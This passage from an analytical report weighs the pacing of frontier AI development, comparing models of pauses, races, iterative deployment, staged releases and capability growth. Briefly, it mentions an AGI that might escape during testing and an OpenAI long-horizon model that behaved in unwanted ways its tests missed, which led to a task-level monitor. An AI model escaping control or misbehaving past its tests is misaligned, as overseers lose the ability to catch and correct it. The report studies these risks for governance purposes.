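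Gan then asks whether a regulator could both cap the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or roughly 1.6 percent for each of the three companies, and ensure that no capability milestone arrives more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. Under one of his rules, a company uses all its compute for safety research in the first year. It then follows its original path a year behind schedule and devotes all its spare compute to safety.

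This rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes in his main case. That 69 percent is the rule's productivity bound, the lowest productivity at which it still keeps both promises. At the main case's productivity, the risk falls to 2 percent. If productivity might be below 57 percent of the main case's, no rule can guarantee both promises.

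Customers would get no service for 30 months. They would lose all the value of service in the first two years but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because the services that follow takeoff are so much more valuable. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the main case, a looser rule with seven and a half months of initial safety work would reduce five-year value by 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent. Few companies could survive two and a half years without customers, so the stricter rule is more useful as a measure of what pacing could achieve than as a proposal.

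The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is roughly as effective as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, so it is not evidence that pacing works. Gan treated the project's system of assessors and caps as a 12-month pause at the beginning, then calculated how much a month of safety research would have to achieve for that pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Each month would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

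### When delay helps and when it hurts

The formula also gives a test for whether a short pause is worthwhile. A month of pause lowers the total risk if

(knowledge gained in the month) × (hazard still ahead) > (state hazard of waiting a month)

At the beginning of Gan's scenario, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is 0.002. The pause would still help if safety research were only about a fiftieth as productive. The benefit shrinks as capability rises, and from month 15.9 a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes things worse. By then the model in use is very dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

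Pacing rules that slow development late can therefore increase the risk of catastrophe. Under one proposal, companies would do their AI research with an older model instead of their best one. If safety research achieved nothing, a 21-month lag would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because most of the delay would come near the end. A fixed limit on the compute for capability research, which spreads the delay more evenly, would raise it by 5.4 points. A cap on monthly risk can also increase total risk. If safety research is half as productive as in the main case, a company that runs at full speed until it reaches the cap, and only then slows down, ends up with a risk 6.6 points higher than if it had never slowed.

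Extra safety work doesn't always require delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company takes compute for safety research from its customers instead of from capability research. Every milestone arrives on its original date, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with the lower starting estimate. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during takeoff. In this scenario, then, safety research accounts for a large part of the benefit of pacing, and delay helps mainly by giving that research more time.

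### Companies and countries that race

A single careful developer cannot set the pace for everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for commercial leadership. Each gains the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, they finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. If only one company slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the rule's benefit is lost.

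The 4.1 percent depends on safety research continuing at the same rate for nearly six years. By month 69, that research would have cut the hazard of any given model by a factor of about 380. That is hard to believe if researchers solve the easiest problems first, as Bostrom expects.

Countries face a similar problem. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower is six months behind the leader and gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of the leader's discoveries to use and needs 12 months to catch up. A leader that slows down alone can therefore stay ahead only temporarily. If the follower keeps racing, some rules that lower the risk from the leader's own AI raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

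An agreement by both countries to pause would avoid this, provided that each could detect secret work by the other and respond in time. In Gan's example, the agreement holds for 18.9 months. A cheating follower would need a year to catch up at the start, but less than six months after two years, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. This catch-up time is also the time the other country has to respond. Once it falls below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than at least one country gains from the agreement. If both countries commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

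The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these figures. Gan's result suggests that an agreement needs cheaper and faster inspection to last five years. It does not show that such a pause must fail, because he assumed values for each government's gains and the cost of monitoring.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself here, is more hopeful about the incentives. He disputes the common view that countries will race whatever their rivals do. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country wins the race to superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival wins, and 10 percent if neither rushes. There is a strong case for rushing if the rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. Each country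 may therefore prefer to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In Gan's model, too, both cooperation and racing can be stable outcomes. Carlsmith warns that a government can cause a race by assuming that one is inevitable, though he accepts that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

### A brief late pause or restraint at every stage

Bostrom and Carlsmith both favour slowing down at some point, but they disagree about when and for how long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as one large step whose danger falls as safety work proceeds. Deaths from disease and old age during the wait serve as the state hazard in his calculation.

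His simplest model gives a formula for the delay that maximises the life expectancy of people alive today:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching immediately and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, to match life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 1 percent of its current level each year, the deaths during a delay outweigh the gain in safety, so the best choice is to launch at once. If the cut is 10 percent a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 50 percent a year it falls to about four years, and at 90 percent to under two. Long delays make sense only when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow work removes too little risk to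 justify waiting and fast work soon removes most of it.

Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once AGI exists and slow down later. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a long decline as the easier problems run out. He therefore advises saving the pause for the end, once AGI exists, and sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

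He also models developers who don't know how dangerous their AGI is but can run imperfect tests on it. The best plan then is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than delay for a fixed time. This works only if developers let the results change their decision.

A pause can go wrong in other ways. If an early pause achieves nothing, people may refuse a later, more useful one. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, and the world stays exposed to existing AI for longer. Bostrom thinks a leading company is relatively unlikely to cause such harm by pausing until its rivals catch up, but he notes that leads are now only a few months long.

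Gan's scenario gives some support to Bostrom's view that safety research is worth more later, but it also shows that waiting helps only under strong assumptions. If research is equally productive throughout and its results last, a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' compute to safety does most good right at the beginning, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge stops working on the strongest models, the best pause begins in month 9.2. Even then, it leaves a risk of 27 percent, only three percentage points lower than a pause at the beginning.

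The two models aren't fully comparable, because Bostrom's pause comes after AGI exists and Gan's comes before capability reaches the top of his range. Bostrom assumes the main danger comes at launch, so keeping an AGI in the laboratory for a year does comparatively little harm. In Gan's model, a very capable system is dangerous every month it operates. If a finished AGI could escape or cause serious harm during testing, Bostrom's late pause would come when the danger is greatest.

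Carlsmith would have developers show at each new level of capability that it is safe to go on to the next, rather than pause once and then resume the race as before. The standard would depend on the circumstances. If unapproved projects were catching up, for example, the developers under restraint might have to accept more risk. Restraint would have to allow safety research on real AI systems, including research by AI, because the extra time is mainly for that research.

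Carlsmith argues for several years of delay by comparing the risks of waiting with the reduction in AI risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and he puts the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation at roughly 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today and to future generations. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

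This threshold is low, and Bostrom's is not much higher. In his simplest model, someone who faces a 50 percent risk should start waiting if a year's work would cut that risk by about 1.2 percentage points. Much of their disagreement about long delays is about how soon safety research slows down and whether to count people not yet born, whom Bostrom leaves out of this analysis.

Carlsmith also has doubts about restraint in practice. A worldwide system strong enough to enforce it could concentrate power dangerously, and a badly designed one might give authoritarian governments the lead. Other risks might grow during the delay, especially if AI makes biological weapons easier to produce. He criticises advocates who would wait for something close to proof of safety, because the dangers of delay continue in the meantime.

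### How much safety a month of research buys

Gan, Bostrom and Carlsmith all depend on how fast research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan derives his figure of 8.3 percent a month from other people's judgments, and it implies that a year of research removes about 64 percent of all later hazard. Bostrom tries a wide range of rates, and his advice varies from launching at once to waiting for many years. Carlsmith needs only a small yearly improvement, but he expects one because the easiest problems in alignment remain unsolved.

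The difference matters most for slowing down near the end of takeoff. An early pause passes Gan's test even if safety research is very weak, because early models do little harm during the pause. Once models are dangerous in themselves, the same delay is worthwhile only if researchers learn quickly. Someone who expects researchers to learn almost nothing should prefer to get through that period fast or not enter it at all.

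Gan concludes that regulators need to measure how much safety research reduces hazard and how well its results carry over to stronger models. He also has to guess where safety knowledge comes from. He assumes that, at the usual level of spending, developers gain half of it without compute set aside for safety research, for example by studying models they have already deployed.

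## How gradual deployment is supposed to reduce danger

Supporters of gradual deployment expect much of the necessary safety knowledge to come from watching each model in use, because use reveals faults that tests miss.

### The feedback loop

A developer releases a model slightly stronger than its last one. Many people use it, in more ways than any team of testers could think of, and some of them run into faults. The developer repairs the model or tightens its safeguards, and turns each fault into a test for later models. Meanwhile, schools, employers and legislators get used to the model and change their rules. The developer then releases the next model and repeats the process.

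OpenAI argued for this loop in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It thought planning without practical experience was very hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Gradual change would give people time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulations, all "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if deployment began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race.

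A second statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), ties the argument to a view of how AI develops. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case, developers could prepare only by practicing on weak models, treating them as if they were far more dangerous than they seem. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

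In the statement, however, OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for later ones, and acknowledges that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. It might then test such a model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model has built without releasing the model itself.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small-scale example of the loop. Staff were using a new model that could work alone for long periods, and it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole task rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably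 more of the misbehaviour. It judged what they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded that the episode strengthened the case for iterative deployment, its name for gradual deployment. The episode is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, so it doesn't show that developers need a public release to find them.

Critics object to how the loop works in practice. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company committed to gradual change would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, with GPT-4 due within months. Alignment researchers told him that they were already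 fully occupied with existing models.

He also argued that models that are harmless in themselves can still add to the danger by speeding up the whole field. In about a year, forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. He thought they had probably overreacted, but if the new date was right, alignment researchers had lost twelve of the twenty years they had expected to have. Researchers therefore need to learn enough from a release to make up for the time they lose.

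*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. He warned that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The loop does depend on some harm occurring, or nearly occurring, outside the laboratory. Its supporters are betting that this harm will be small and will prevent something much worse.

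### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. It announced the model in February but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company feared that people would use large language models to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. Many academics thought the fear was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

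OpenAI announced in May that it would release the model in stages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a medium version that month, a large one in August and an extra-large one in November. In *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explain that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Findings from the smaller versions would guide decisions about the larger ones, according to a passage from their report quoted by VentureBeat. In August, OpenAI said that a discovery by one of its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the largest version, which had 1.558 billion parameters.

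OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The experiment had two limits. OpenAI had already built all four versions, so the stages controlled what it published but not what it could build. OpenAI also didn't have sole control over the timing, because several outside researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

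In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", which it attributed to its earlier belief in a sudden leap to AGI. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputed this on X. He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. He also said that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden leaps, and that many security experts thanked the company for that caution at the time.

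Brundage was more worried about the lesson OpenAI might draw. Nolan reports that Brundage thought the statement set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are considered alarmists, and a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it stops releasing models. He called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

The record supports Brundage's description of the release. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake, because a precaution against a one-in-ten risk will look unnecessary nine times out of ten. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar argument in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Nobody in 2019 knew what the full model would make possible, and the critics wanted OpenAI to publish it immediately and irreversibly. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly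 to find out when to stop. If they wait for visible harm while capability grows exponentially, he expects them to react too late.

He also thinks developers can release models more boldly if they keep them on their own servers, because they can still switch them off.

### What has to go right

The loop prevents a catastrophe only if four conditions hold. The fault that would make a stronger model dangerous must appear in a weaker one, and it must appear before the next step. Someone must then notice the fault and understand what it means, and someone must act on it.

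Even when each condition is fairly likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold can be low. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that a weaker model has the fault in a visible form, an 80 percent chance that the fault shows in time, and a 50 percent chance that someone recognises it. The chance of finding the fault is then 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 30 percent. If developers act on half the faults they find, the chance that one model leads to a correction is 15 percent.

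The loop gets its strength from repetition. With n intermediate models before the threshold, each an independent chance to find and correct the fault, the chance of correction is

1 − (1 − 0.15)ⁿ

This gives 28 percent for two intermediate models and 73 percent for eight. If the answer to thesis B were this simple, developers should take as many small steps as possible.

The models are unlikely to be independent, though. One company's models tend to share training methods, tests and staff, so a fault that goes unnoticed in one may well go unnoticed in all of them. In an extreme case, there is a 30 percent chance that the fault is noticed in every model and a 70 percent chance that it is noticed in none. Each model is still as likely to expose the fault as before, but the chance of correction cannot exceed 30 percent, however many models are released.

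A developer's responses to different faults may also be correlated. A company that ignored the last fault because a rival was close behind will probably ignore the next one for the same reason. The table includes a case in which the developer is equally likely to act on every fault it finds or on none.

| Chance of correction | 2 intermediate models | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is an independent chance | 28% | 73% | 93% |
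| The developer acts on every fault it finds, or on none | 26% | 47% | 50% |
| Every model reveals the fault, or none does | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| The fault never shows below the threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is close to what Soares expects of the most dangerous faults. If he is right, gradual deployment does nothing about them, however small the steps are. In the two middle rows, gradual deployment helps at first, but going from eight models to sixteen adds almost no benefit. At that point, a different kind of test, or a regulator able to force a response, would help more than another release.

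Time matters as well as the number of steps. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of revealing the fault in three months of use, and longer use raises this chance. A model used for a year then has a 76 percent chance of revealing the fault, and two such models give a 62 percent chance of correction. Eight models used for three months each take the same two years and give a 73 percent chance of correction. Most of the advantage of eight models over two in the first row therefore comes from 24 months of use rather than six. This supports Alexander's complaint that OpenAI released models in quick succession without waiting to learn from them.

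Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. Small changes help because the next model then resembles the one people have already used. Frequent releases help only if each model stays in use long enough for its faults to appear. Trager doubted that OpenAI could meet his standard, since some of its new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones.

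### Learning by waiting and learning from use

Economists have modeled how fast society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. Their advice depends heavily on whether people learn about the harm by waiting or by using the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, a new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but the new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Any disaster comes at a random time that doesn't depend on how many industries use the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore mildly reassuring, however widely the technology is used.

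In one example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to start with the industries where harm would be smallest and speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

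If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Surprisingly, faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the harm from being unable to abandon it. Most of the technology's benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices less. This result holds only where the damage would exceed the value of what the technology produces; if the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

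They also find that companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to let low-risk industries adopt it freely while keeping it out of high-risk ones until it has a longer safety record.

The model's main weakness when applied to AI is that it assumes the technology improves at the same rate however few people use it. Slow adoption therefore limits exposure but doesn't slow the growth of capability, so the model applies to releases but is little help in judging scale-ups. Acemoglu and Lensman note that people might learn about misuse from early use, which could justify experiments in a few industries.

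Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the idea that people learn about AI's harms by using it. In his model, a planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that period's adoption as a fraction of full adoption. The planner therefore learns nothing if nobody uses AI, and finds out for certain whether it is harmful if adoption is full.

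Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the planner gives the second period 90 percent of the weight of the first. If the chance of harm is 28 percent, the expected result of the first period is 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12. A planner who could learn nothing would refuse. But if use reveals the harm and the planner can withdraw AI afterwards, full adoption is worth

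−0.12 + 0.9 × 0.72 × 1 = 0.53

The second term is the benefit of continuing in the 72 percent of cases where AI proves safe. The planner accepts a small expected loss at first to learn what to do later. This is the simplest form of OpenAI's argument.

Adoption that nobody can reverse changes the result. The same planner would then adopt AI at only about 42 percent of full scale, enough to have a reasonable chance of learning the truth without being committed to all of the damage. An optimist who would have adopted fully if there were nothing to learn may hold some adoption back. Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without any public use:

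| Effect of learning on early adoption | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| People learn in the lab or by waiting | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

He thinks laboratory tests predict harm well when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside, as they often do for medicines and building materials. The tests are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a test might show that AI makes it harder to assess students but miss the new ways of learning that students develop over several years.

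Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats fears about AGI as a separate matter. The case for use is strong for these harms but much weaker for the one-shot problems that Soares fears, because the planner in Gans's model always survives the bad news and has a second period in which to respond. Gradual deployment therefore reduces danger only if faults cause some damage in weak models without causing a disaster.

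### Speed limits that respond to evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can scale up a technology but can't scale it back down. The company learns each time it scales up, and also as time passes. It gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly, so it is too willing to take risks. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or what it wants.

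The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would choose to scale the technology, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. The regulator raises the limit after good news and may leave it unchanged after bad news. Below the limit, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax.

The regulator can let the company choose its own speed below the limit, even though the company may know more, because the company is more inclined to take risks. If it still prefers to hold back, perhaps because it has private evidence of danger or expects some soon, society gains from the delay too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy does better in the worst case, over everything the company might know or want. If there are only finitely many levels of technology, this is also the only such policy that a regulator would never have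 reason to abandon later.

The result supports gradual scaling without assuming anything about where the threshold lies, but it doesn't specify a figure for the limit, who should set it, or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also say the pause on giant AI experiments that many public figures called for in 2023 seems premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a lot from stronger models, which haven't caused significant harm.

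Their model also shows why experience with weak AI models may not be enough. Some side effects appear only after a powerful technology has been in use for a long time. A developer might know how a weak model behaves over two years and how a strong one behaves over two weeks, and still not know how the strong one behaves over two years.

### When the consequences come late

Slow side effects are a serious problem for gradual deployment, because a developer may take several more steps before learning that an earlier one was a mistake. If a company releases a model every three months and a fault in the first takes a year to appear, the company will have released four more models by then, and all of them may have the same fault. Making the steps smaller doesn't help if the company takes them more often.

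Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study this problem in general, with climate change and pandemics as their examples. A planner raises some quantity, such as carbon dioxide in the air, towards an unknown threshold. Crossing it triggers a catastrophe that arrives only after a random delay. They compare the planner to a skater on ice that gets thinner away from the shore, who can still turn back after the first crack, until the ice breaks. In their model, however, the planner cannot see when the catastrophe has been triggered.

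They call the chance that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy of the past". In the earlier example of the ten paving stones, suppose the mine always explodes, but after a random delay that averages 12 months. Two walkers have each taken five steps without an explosion and are about to take the sixth. One takes a step every month and the other every six months.

A mine under a stone that someone trod on t months ago has a chance of e^(−t/12) of not having exploded yet. Each stone had a 0.1 chance of hiding the mine, so for the fast walker the chance of having trodden on it and heard nothing is

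0.1 × (0.92 + 0.85 + 0.78 + 0.72 + 0.66) = 0.39

The chance that the mine lies under one of the five stones ahead is 0.5. Given that nothing has exploded, the chance that the fast walker has already stepped on the mine is 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.5), or about 44 percent. For the slow walker, the same calculation gives 22 percent. If stepping on the mine set it off immediately, both chances would be zero.

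Both walkers have the same clean record, but the fast walker's is much weaker evidence of safety. If the fast walker stood still for a year and heard nothing, the 44 percent would fall to 22 percent. A run of uneventful AI releases is likewise weak evidence if most of the releases are recent.

Slowing down releases does not make any individual scale-up safer. It gives developers better information before the next one, which helps only if they would stop or reverse course in response to bad news. In Liski and Salanié's model, the only bad news is the catastrophe itself, so the planner can gain reassurance by waiting but gets no advance warning. Gradual deployment is more likely to help if an AI fault causes minor problems before a catastrophe, and if those problems appear before the next few releases.

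Liski and Salanié find that the best response to a high legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. If it would, the planner should pull back sharply, wait until the danger from past steps has mostly faded, and then advance again, perhaps further than before. If retreating would achieve little, a planner who fears that the catastrophe is already on its way should take more risks, to enjoy the benefits while they last.

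Whether gradual deployment makes AI less dangerous depends partly on how a company releases its models. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers while it investigates a problem, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

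## Whether progress can be kept to small steps

Gradual deployment also depends on the size of each step. Companies decide when to release a model, but they can keep the steps small only if the technology can improve gradually.

### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's plan for building AGI without severe harm relies on progress coming in small steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists "approximate continuity" as one of the plan's assumptions, meaning that general AI capability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually.

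If AI advances in small steps, researchers can try their safety methods on each model and discover their mistakes as capability rises. They can also prepare for the next several scale-ups and leave preparing for much stronger models until later. Shah and colleagues think developers would very probably miss some major problem if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete. They expect a better outcome because AI progress so far does not appear to be that discontinuous.

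Shah and colleagues assume that a moderate increase in compute and research effort should bring a moderate gain in capability, whether the increase takes a year or a week. They assume no limit on the speed of progress, because AI systems that automate research could produce better AI systems, which would automate more research. People might then have very little time to notice problems and react, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work.

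Tom Davidson has pointed out that smooth growth can still be very fast. A quantity that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large after a year.

### How smooth progress has been

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 6.5 months over the whole record.

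If the current rate continues, the 27-hour horizon will grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, within a year. Each new model's horizon would then be about 1.8 times as long as the last one's if a company released a model every three months, and 10 times as long if it released one a year. When progress speeds up, a company can keep its steps the same size only by releasing more often, which leaves people less time to find faults in each model.

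Progress has also sped up on other measures without a sudden leap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining results from many tests grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redacted study behind the recent shift in forecasts, found a later change in Anthropic's own records. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for three models stronger than any the public had seen. The scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, though METR considers any speed-up from 1.3 to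 3 times possible.

Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models rule this out. People who see only some of a company's models may therefore mistake acceleration for a jump, and they also see larger steps from one model to the next than the company's staff do.

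Even a real jump at Mythos would not have refuted approximate continuity. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company that greatly increases its inputs all at once should expect a large gain, so continuity makes small steps possible but does not ensure that companies will take them.

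Naam disputes how much these measurements reveal about ordinary work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest, and improving more slowly than forecasters expected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports his claim about task length. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far short of a 27-hour horizon. But that figure had doubled from 23 percent in March, seven months earlier, so progress on these messier tasks was also fast.

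Progress is also uneven across skills. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful.

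This unevenness makes approximate continuity less reassuring. A model may cross the threshold because of one skill, and that skill can improve suddenly even when the average across skills rises smoothly.

### Why compute is a poor measure of a step

People often measure a scale-up by its training compute, which is easy for regulators to count but leaves out much of what makes a model stronger.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.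 At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore allow stronger models every year.

Part of the gain comes from a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. In the second, developers reward the model for results such as correct solutions and working code. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

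IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

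OpenAI's models followed the same pattern for years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz writes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from training done after pretraining. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. It is therefore hard to predict from a smooth loss curve what the next model will be able to do.

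Capability also depends on how much compute a model gets while it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A model could therefore pass a safety test on a small token budget and later reach a dangerous level of capability when someone gives it a larger one.

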